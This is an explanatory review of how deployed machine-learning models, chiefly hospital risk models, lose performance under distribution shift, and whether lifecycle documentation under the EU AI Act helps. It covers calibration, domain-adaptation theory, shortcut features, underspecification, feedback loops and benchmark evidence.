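# Performance loss in deployed AI when conditions change, and whether lifecycle documentation reduces it

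## What distribution shift is, and what lifecycle documents are meant to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine learning system and the data it processes in use. It can make a system that did well in testing perform worse in use. One policy response is to require developers to document how long a system is expected to work and what maintenance it needs. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has such a rule.

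A hypothetical model estimates each hospital patient's probability of developing acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during their stay. A company builds it from training data, the records of 80,000 past admissions at one university hospital. Each record holds inputs, such as age, blood results and medication, and an outcome label showing whether the patient actually developed a kidney injury. The company then runs the finished model on test data, another 20,000 admissions it set aside from the same hospital and the same years. It sells the model to a regional hospital, where the records of admitted patients are the deployment data. The model is locked, meaning that its parameters do not change after release.

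Differences can arise at each of these steps. While assembling the training data, the company may have dropped patients with missing blood tests, making its records more complete than those of real admissions. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* that leaving out poor or borderline images similarly inflates a model's measured performance. The test data come from the same hospital, laboratory and years as the training data, so a good score on them is little evidence of how the model will perform at any other hospital. Almost anything may be different at the regional hospital. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list common causes in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*: new measuring devices, software updates that redefine a variable, mergers that bring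 in rural patients, new treatments, and payment rules that change which diagnoses doctors record.

Some of these changes are hard for anyone on the ward to see. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three ways. The pixels differed only subtly, but a model that traced the layers of the eye correctly in one version made errors in the other two. In *dashi*, a paper on software for detecting shifts, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent failures" for systems that keep producing predictions after the conditions behind them have changed and give no warning.

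### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually sort shifts by what changes and what stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, gives typical definitions that apply easily to the kidney model.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The regional hospital admits older patients, but a 75-year-old with given blood results runs the same risk in both hospitals.
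- Prevalence shift, also called label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common while cases of each kind look the same as before. An outbreak of an infection that damages kidneys doubles the number of injuries, and the injured patients have the same sort of records as earlier ones.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome itself changes. The hospital adopts a protective treatment, and patients with the same readings now run a lower risk.

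Real shifts are seldom of only one type. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the mix of inputs and the relation between input and outcome can change together, and that a remedy designed for only one of these changes will then fall short. The labels are still useful because different types of shift need different repairs, but a hospital that sees its alerts getting worse does not know at first which type it has.

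Drift happens when the university hospital's own patients, equipment and treatments change over the years, and the model may slowly become less accurate there. At the regional hospital, the model may be wrong from the first day. New users can have a similar effect even where the patients are alike, because people record things differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians. About 20% of the variation in whether a patient's record showed hormonal therapy came from differences between clinicians. A follow-up survey found that some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

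The distinction matters for documents because an expected lifetime addresses only change over time. The expected lifetime is the period for which the provider says the system will work as intended, given stated maintenance. It does not help a hospital whose patients the model never suited.

*Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of test: on later data from the same hospital (temporal), on data from another place (geographical), and on data from another clinical context, such as children instead of adults (domain). A model that passes one kind may fail another. Clinical researchers call all such testing "validation". External validation, in its narrow sense, means testing a finished model on data from a place that did not supply its training data. Some authors, including de Hond and colleagues, also count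 later data from the same place. The AI Act instead uses "validation data" for data that help developers tune a model before they finish it.

### Measuring a loss

Whether performance has fallen depends on which aspect one measures. For a risk model, the two that matter most are whether it ranks patients correctly by risk and whether its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

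The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), often called the c-statistic in medical papers. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

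A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the kidney model sorts 1,000 patients at the regional hospital into three risk groups.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Injuries predicted | Injuries that occur | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 30 | 10% |
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 12 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 124 | 62 | 6.2% |

Patients in the higher groups do have higher risks, so the order is right, and the AUROC is about 0.74. But every predicted risk is twice what it should be. Halving them all would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a real ovarian cancer model. Dividing its probabilities by 100 does not change the AUROC, even though a woman at extreme risk would then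 be advised against major surgery.

Two numbers summarise calibration. The calibration intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means overestimation. In the example it is about −0.84 on the log-odds scale. The calibration slope measures whether the spread of the predictions is right. Its ideal value is 1, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. In the example it is about 0.9, so nearly all of the miscalibration is in the average.

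Overstated risks matter when they guide treatment. Suppose the ward gives a preventive treatment with side effects to everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, having judged that up to five treatments per true case is acceptable. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. With the overstated risks, the ward treats 400 patients, of whom 50 would have had an injury, and the model has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 63%. After the risks are corrected by halving them, the ward treats 100 patients, of whom 20 would have had an injury. Sensitivity falls to 32% and specificity rises to 91%. Judged by sensitivity alone, the uncorrected model looks better, but it led the ward to treat eight patients per true case, well above its limit of five.

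This happens with real models. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that an outside team had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overstated risk, which would have led to overtreatment. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

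The gap can also open over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues (2023) summarise its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the widening gap.

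All of these measures need outcome labels, which are often the limiting factor. A kidney injury shows up within days, but a prediction of ten-year cardiovascular risk takes a decade to check. Without labels, a hospital can still watch for changes in the inputs or the predictions, as Guan and colleagues describe, but a change in either does not prove that accuracy has fallen. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats the scarcity of labels after deployment as an open problem, even for prevalence shift, where monitoring requires only an estimate of how common the outcome has become. Labels can also be opinions. In another study that the 2023 paper cites, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

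### What different evidence can show

Theory can show that a performance loss is possible, and under what assumptions, but not how common it is. In experiments on stored data, researchers run old records through a model, which lets them control exactly what changes. However, those predictions aren't used to treat patients, and the records researchers choose may not resemble any real deployment.

Follow-up of a system in use comes closer to what people want to know, but acting on the system's predictions can distort the results. If the kidney model flags a patient and the ward prevents the injury, the outcome is recorded as "no injury" and a useful prediction counts as a mistake. Tests at new sites avoid this where staff have not yet acted on the model, but each test covers only one place at one time, described as a "snapshot" in the 2023 paper. Incident reports can show in detail how a failure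 happened, but not how often such failures occur, because nobody counts the systems that worked or the failures that went unreported.

### From document to repair

In the kidney example, the company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. The regional hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms follow the AI Act's definitions in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*. The distinction matters because the company knows what went into the model, while the hospital knows what has changed on its wards.

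Lifecycle documentation is meant to bridge that gap with written information from the provider on a system's limits, expected lifetime, planned changes, monitoring and maintenance. For high-risk systems, *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to include the expected lifetime and the frequency of maintenance. Other formats are voluntary or narrower. A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page "Model Facts" label that tells front-line clinicians when to use a model's output and when not to. *TechOps* (2025), a set of templates for the AI Act, has separate documents for the data, the model and the whole system.

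No document corrects a probability by itself. For the company's paperwork to help a patient at the regional hospital, a chain of things has to happen:

1. The provider knows the limits. A company that has tested its model at one hospital may have no idea how it does elsewhere or how long it will last.
2. The provider writes them down, specifically enough to act on. "Monitor performance regularly" gives the hospital much less to work with than "compare predicted with actual injuries every three months".
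3. Somebody at the deployer reads the document, and that person has the authority or the contacts to do something about it.
4. The deployer checks performance, which takes outcome labels, staff time and a suitable measure.
5. The check finds the loss. In the example above, a check of the AUROC alone would miss it.
6. The provider or the deployer repairs the system or withdraws it.

The right fix depends on how the model is failing. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without refitting the model, would fix the kidney model's doubled risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that the standard method cannot improve ranking because it leaves patients in the same order. If a model has started to rank patients badly, it needs retraining on newer or local data, or the hospital has to stop using it.

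A common idea is that documents help by informing the people who use a system. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, a 2024 review of documentation frameworks, identified this as one of four theories of how documentation could help, and found little direct evidence linking documents to better outcomes.

Hospitals can also detect and respond to performance loss without being prompted by a document. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alert model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the alerts had become spurious. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the hospital's own committee for clinical AI made the decision. A hospital with such a committee might catch many losses whatever the provider had written, while one without it might file the instructions and never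 run a check. Finding a good document alongside a repaired model therefore doesn't show that the document made a difference, because the check or repair might have happened without it.

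## Theory: why a good test score can fail to carry over

A test score estimates an average. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true outcome is y. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If P is the distribution behind the test records, the model's expected loss is

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P.

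The regional hospital, however, needs to know R(f, Q), where Q is the distribution of its own patients. Testing the kidney model on another 100,000 university admissions would make the estimate of R(f, P) more precise but would not improve the estimate of R(f, Q).

The three kinds of shift come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which one can do in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

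P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the chance of an injury for a patient with given readings, and P(X | Y) describes the records of injured and uninjured patients. Covariate shift changes only P(X) in the first line, and prevalence shift changes only P(Y) in the second. Concept shift changes P(Y | X), and in the strict version that Fernández-Narro and colleagues use, P(X) stays the same.

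These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so if injuries become rarer but injured and uninjured patients each look the same as before, the risk for a patient with given readings must fall. A prevalence shift therefore also changes the relation between input and outcome, but the new prevalence alone determines that change. In a general concept shift, the risk can rise for some patients and fall for others in any pattern, which makes the shift much harder to correct.

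### Reweighting the test data

Under covariate shift there is a neat way to get from the old hospital to the new one. Because P(Y | X) is the same in both,

R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) · P(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P(x) · P(y | x) · w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y), with w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

So the expected loss at the regional hospital is a weighted average over the university's test patients, in which a patient counts more if similar patients are more common at the regional hospital than at the university. This method, called importance weighting, requires input records from the regional hospital to estimate the weights, but no outcome labels from there.

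Reweighting is unreliable where the old data are sparse. Suppose 1% of the university's 20,000 test patients are over 85, compared with 20% at the regional hospital. Each of those 200 patients gets a weight of 20, and everyone else gets about 0.8. A fifth of the estimate then rests on 200 people, and by the usual formula for weighted samples, the 20,000 records are only as informative as about 4,300 unweighted ones. If the university had admitted nobody over 85, P(x) would be zero for those patients, their weight would be undefined, and the test data could not support any estimate for them. Guan and colleagues treat inputs outside the range of the training data as a separate cause of failure, because a single one can produce a confident wrong answer. The more variables a model uses, the more combinations of values will be missing from one hospital's data.

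### Three calculations

If only one thing changes, and one knows what it is, arithmetic is enough to work out the damage.

Suppose a kidney alert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 10% of patients develop an injury. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have an injury, and the alert flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 others. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 80 / 170, or about 47%. If the prevalence falls to 2%, the alert flags 16 of 20 cases and 98 of 980 others, and the positive predictive value falls to 16 / 114, or about 14%. Staff then see about six false alarms for each true one, up from about one. The calculation assumes a pure prevalence shift and an unchanged alert threshold, because sensitivity and specificity would otherwise change. If the remaining injuries are also milder and harder to detect, sensitivity drops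 too, and the positive predictive value is below 14%.

The second case is a change in the mix of patients. If a model is right for 95% of patients in one group and 75% in another, and 90% of patients are in the first group, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. With equal numbers in each group, overall accuracy falls to 85%, even though the model is as accurate as before within each group. This calculation is importance weighting with two kinds of patient. It holds if accuracy within each group carries over, which requires the patients in each group to resemble the earlier ones and face the same risks. One cannot average AUROCs in the same way, because the AUROC also depends on comparisons between patients in different groups.

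The third calculation corrects a predicted risk for a new prevalence. Bayes' rule gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new prevalence − log-odds of the old prevalence.

A predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the correction subtracts 1.69, which gives log-odds of −2.54, or a risk of about 7%. If prevalence rises, the correction increases the predicted risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate that predicts too little risk at a hospital with a 20% rate. A predicted 30% there should be about 49%. The correction assumes that the model was well calibrated at the old prevalence, that someone knows the new prevalence, and that only prevalence has changed.

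That last assumption matters most because injuries could also fall from 10% to 2% if the regional hospital admits healthier patients, with the risk for any given set of readings unchanged. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would still have a risk of 30%, and "correcting" it to 7% would understate the danger by a factor of four. The drop in injuries would be the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the correction is right or a serious mistake.

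### A bound on error in a new setting

Can one say anything without assuming a particular kind of shift? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists their work among the field's cornerstone results. For a yes-or-no classifier h, with probability at least 1 − δ,

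εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + 4√[(2k · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

- εₜ(h) is the error rate in the new setting (the "target"), and εₛ(h) is the error rate in the old one (the "source").
- D measures how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers from the same family as h and compare how often they disagree in each setting. D is twice the largest gap one can find, so it runs from 0 to 2. One can approximate such a divergence from unlabelled records by training a classifier to tell which hospital a record came from.
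- The square-root term allows for estimating D from only m unlabelled records per setting. The number k is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is.
- λ is the smallest combined error, old setting plus new, that any single classifier in the family can reach.

The proof compares h with another classifier, h*. If h* does well at both hospitals, h can do badly at the new one only if it often disagrees with h* there, and ½D limits how much more often the two can disagree at the new hospital than at the old one. If no classifier does well at both, λ is large and the bound guarantees little.

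The bound has several problems as a forecast for a real hospital. The first is that it can be too loose to be useful. For a linear classifier with 50 inputs, k is 51. With 20,000 unlabelled records from each hospital and δ at 5%, the square-root term alone is 0.93. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing even before the other terms are added. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 11 million records from each hospital, and a neural network would usually need far more.

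D is also a worst case over all pairs of classifiers in the family. If the regional hospital's records carry a different laboratory code, some pairs of classifiers will disagree on every record there and on none at the university, and D will be close to its maximum even if the kidney model ignores the code. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that finding the worst pair is also hard. λ depends on outcomes in the new setting, which the hospital lacks. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small in the cases they cared about. Their example is a spam filter moving to a new user, and people mostly agree on what spam is. A hospital that has just changed how it treats patients at risk of kidney injury has less reason to expect a small λ.

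Even if all four terms were known, the bound would only give an upper limit on the misclassification rate. A ward would not choose to judge a model by that rate, because where 6% of patients have an injury, a model that never flags anyone is wrong only 6% of the time. The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and λ is the item on it that better input data cannot fix.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

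Suppose two regional hospitals have patients with the same distribution of inputs. At one, risks are the same as at the university. At the other, a new drug has halved the risk for everyone with poor blood results. The model computes its predictions from the inputs, so the distribution of predictions is also the same at both hospitals. Any statistic that uses only inputs and predictions will therefore have the same distribution at both, however large the sample. But the model's expected loss differs between them, and no monitoring method can detect this without data on outcomes or knowledge of the drug.

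A hospital can estimate a change in prevalence without labels if it assumes that the alert's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. In the first calculation above, the alert flagged 17% of patients at a prevalence of 10% and 11.4% at a prevalence of 2%. A hospital that sees its alert rate fall to 11.4% can therefore solve for the new prevalence: (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02. But the alert rate cannot confirm the assumption, because an influx of healthier patients or a change in how the laboratory reports results could produce the same 11.4%.

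The best evidence of a concept shift may come from outside the data. Clinicians know when a ward adopts a new drug or guideline, well before there are enough outcomes to measure its effect.

### Shortcut features

The inputs a model relies on determine which shifts reduce its performance. A shortcut feature is one that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. In a well-known case, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was a very good predictor. But the model is meant to help doctors before they make that judgement, when there is no ink.

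*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to illustrate what it calls a structural failure. The doctor's marks may reflect things that aren't otherwise visible in the image, so the model with the best possible test score has to use them. Better training on the same data will not help, because relying on this shortcut improves the test score.

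Hospital records contain many subtler shortcuts. A clinician who is worried about a patient orders more tests, so the orders themselves predict trouble. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models with full records. A model can legitimately use the orders, because they are in the record when it makes its prediction, but it may be detecting that staff have already noticed the problem.

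Yang and colleagues also cite two tests of Epic's sepsis model. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the testers excluded predictions made after there were signs that clinicians were planning treatment. For an updated version, a similar restriction lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dependence on clinicians' actions should therefore be checked for each model. The size of the drop is also an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on this shortcut, because excluding later predictions changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them.

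### Underspecification

A shortcut of this kind should affect every model trained on the same data in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to a different problem, which they call underspecification. Training often has many solutions with nearly equal test scores, and arbitrary details decide which one it produces.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well, and more early data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

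The same thing happens in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary starting values in training. Two of the versions had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth. The AUROC also varied more across the ten versions on the new camera type than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images (287 instead of 3,712) would not easily explain all of the extra variation.

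The researchers then did this with a real model for acute kidney injury, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three variants of the network. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they picked out rare events. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of each entry and deleting blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should have little effect on a model that relies on signs of kidney trouble, but they would affect one that relies on doctors ordering extra tests at odd hours when they are worried about a patient. Performance fell, and the versions' scores differed more than before. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the altered records changed decisions mostly for different patients and times.

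These were artificial changes to stored records, so they don't show how often underspecification causes harm on real wards. They do show that the usual test score could not have revealed the problem. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test. Where the problem is underspecification, a developer who knows what to require may therefore get a model that carries over to new conditions without giving up any of the test score, as they would have to with the ink marks.

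A test result from a new camera or a new hospital applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the provider retrains the model with the same code and gets the same test score, the new version may still respond differently to the next change in conditions, so the earlier result no longer applies to it.

### Feedback from predictions to outcomes

People act on predictions and their actions change outcomes, so the distribution Q, which we have so far treated as independent of the model, can depend on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this dependence. If θ are the model's parameters and Q(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying it, then the performative risk is R(θ, Q(θ)). Changing the model changes both how well it fits the data and the data themselves.

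The paper's main example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Its coin-flip model, applied here to loans with invented numbers, shows the effect of retraining. Without any model, risky borrowers default 70% of the time and safe ones 30%. The bank trains a model on these figures and uses its predictions to set interest rates. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate ends up 0.2 points above or below its no-model level. Default rates therefore move to 74% and 26%, then to 74.8% and 25.2% after the bank retrains. They eventually settle at 75% and 25%, where predictions match outcomes and retraining changes nothing.

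Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one if the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped (strongly convex) and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any method of continuous updating whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

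A stable model can still make outcomes worse, and another model may have lower error. In the loan example, the model ends up perfectly calibrated, but risky borrowers default more often than they would have without it. A model that predicted 83% and 17% would have a slightly lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because exaggerated predictions make people's outcomes more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk.

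In medicine the feedback often runs the other way, because warnings are meant to prevent the outcomes they predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the distribution of outcomes may change as users respond to predictions. Suppose a well-calibrated kidney model gives 100 patients a risk of 40% and 900 patients a risk of 5%. The ward treats everyone above 30%, and the treatment halves their risk. Injuries in the top group fall from 40 to 20. The model now appears to overstate that group's risk by a factor of two, and its AUROC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.61. The top group looks just like that of the badly calibrated model in the previous section, even though this model still correctly predicts patients' risk without treatment.

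If the hospital tries to fix the model by recalibrating it so that the top group's predicted risk is 20%, those patients fall below the treatment threshold, the ward stops treating them, and the 20 injuries come back. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the opposite problem with a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for one group of transplant patients, and the rule is to withhold ECMO below 10%. The patients die without it. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for the group, and the data now seem to justify the rule.

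Measured performance can therefore rise while patients do worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in a simple setting with one yes-or-no input, the same treatment for everyone before the model was introduced, and a mix of patients that stays the same.

| Who is treated under the model | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
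|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The kidney ward is an example of the first row. For the last row, van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to all its late-stage cancer patients and now gives it only to those a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helped most. Those patients then die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUROC.

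They also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated on the old data and again after deployment, then using it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment had no effect. The proof assumes that everyone or no one was treated before deployment, which is rare in real hospitals, and real calibration is never perfect, so good calibration doesn't justify scrapping a model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat steady calibration as proof that a model is helping.

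To tell a failing model from a successful one, a hospital can pause the intervention for a while, or assign it at random, and measure the model on the patients who didn't get it. Without such a change, looking only at untreated patients doesn't work, because they are mostly the low-risk ones. Reweighting them to resemble the whole ward fails for the same reason that importance weighting fails without overlap. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note that hospitals often assign treatment by a fixed cut-off, which leaves no untreated patients above it to give more weight to. They also developed a way to include the treated patients when treatment is randomised, which makes better use of a small sample. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether the model helps patients by randomising which caregivers have access to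 it and comparing outcomes. All of these methods take far more resources than a quarterly check of predictions against outcomes.

### What has to be measured

Estimating a system's expected lifetime requires an assumption about how fast conditions will change, but none of these formulas include calendar time. Suppose the prevalence of kidney injury falls from 10% to 2%. At half a percentage point a year, the fall takes 16 years, and an annual check will catch it early. If a change in coding rules causes the same fall in a month, an annual check could leave the ward with a positive predictive value of 14% for most of a year. Only empirical evidence can show which kinds of shift hospitals and other users meet, how large they are and how quickly they arrive.

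## Experiments on stored data

Much of the evidence on how large these shifts are comes from experiments on stored records, which follow two main designs. In a benchmark, researchers split a dataset so that the test records differ from the training records in a known way, for example by coming from another hospital. In a replay, they train a model on old records and score it on later ones, as though it had been in use throughout. A replay of the kidney model might train it on admissions from 2012 and score it on admissions from each later year up to 2020.

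Nobody acts on the predictions in either design, so the feedback described in the previous section cannot distort the results, although the records still reflect the treatment patients received at the time. The experiment also leaves out the other ways people respond to problems, so a replay shows only how a model performs when nobody intervenes. In deployment, clinicians may learn to ignore a bad alert, a data manager may notice that a laboratory code has changed, or someone may call the provider.

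### A new test set from the same source

In an influential early experiment, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

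To find out why, they split the change in error into three parts. Write L for a model's measured error on the old test set and L′ for its error on the new one, with P and P′ for the distributions behind them. Then

L′ − L = [L′ − R(f, P′)] + [R(f, P′) − R(f, P)] + [R(f, P) − L].

The first bracket is chance variation in which pictures were sampled. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, it should be no more than about one point in either direction. The last bracket is overfitting to the old test set. The results don't fit that explanation, although it seemed likely after researchers had spent years tuning models against the same pictures. Overfitting should have made the newest models gain least on the new pictures, but each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference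 between the pictures themselves.

The difference depended on how Recht and colleagues selected pictures during data cleaning. For each ImageNet picture, they knew what share of workers had agreed that it showed the named object. When they selected pictures to match the original test set on this measure, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set. When they selected the pictures with the highest agreement, it was 2.1 points higher. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

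Even the matched set may have been harder than intended. Agreement measured on about ten workers per picture is noisy, and matching on a noisy measure can introduce bias. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured the agreement, corrected for the bias, and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that models are fragile, but it is still good evidence that the way records are picked can change a test score by ten points. That matters to any hospital comparing its own figures with a provider's.

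### Benchmarks selected for their losses

Later benchmarks used shifts that occur in real applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for *WILDS*, with changes such as new hospitals, new cameras, later years and new users. They included only datasets with a clear loss in performance, and they described several other real shifts that they left out because performance hardly fell.

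| Task | Change | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift | In WILDS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | Yes |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (worst region) | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Completing method and class names in computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% | Yes |
| Recognising objects in driving scenes | New York to California | 87.9% | 86.9% | No |
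| Recognising objects in driving scenes | All hours to non-daytime only | 87.1% | 89.7% | No |

In tests on customer reviews, training on newer data helped only a little. A model trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on the later years was at most 1.1 points better. For Yelp reviews of businesses, the largest difference was about 3 points.

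Some of the WILDS gaps also measure something other than a change in conditions. In toxic comment detection, the 36.2-point gap is between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served demographic group. That failing is serious, but the model had it from the start. Koh and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a different cause, in records of people New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A model that predicted who had one performed very differently across racial groups and boroughs. Training it only on Black pedestrians, or only on stops in the Bronx, changed its positive predictive value for that group by less than 0.005. The groups with the worst results made up most of the data, so the cause was probably noisier records, perhaps due to biased policing, rather than too few examples.

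In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier years of five datasets, including yearbook portraits, news headlines and hospital records, and tested them on later years. Performance fell by 20% on average. They included only datasets that showed a substantial loss, so this average doesn't represent datasets in general. They also required the loss to be gradual, which excludes the sudden changes that a hospital might find hardest to handle.

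*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is the closest equivalent for data in tables, which most risk models use. It covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, again chosen because a well-tuned model showed a statistically significant gap. The losses ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region of the United States, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. The median was 5.1 points. The loss for predicting repayment of home-equity loans was among the largest, at 22.6 points. Losses on the seven tasks involving diagnoses, blood lead levels or hospital outcomes were all between 3.4 and 6.3 points.

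These are moderate losses for fairly drastic splits. The loan task tests the model on applicants from a different band of estimated risk than those it was trained on, and two of the intensive-care tasks test it on patients with a different type of insurance. A lender or hospital would rarely train a model on one group and use it only on the other.

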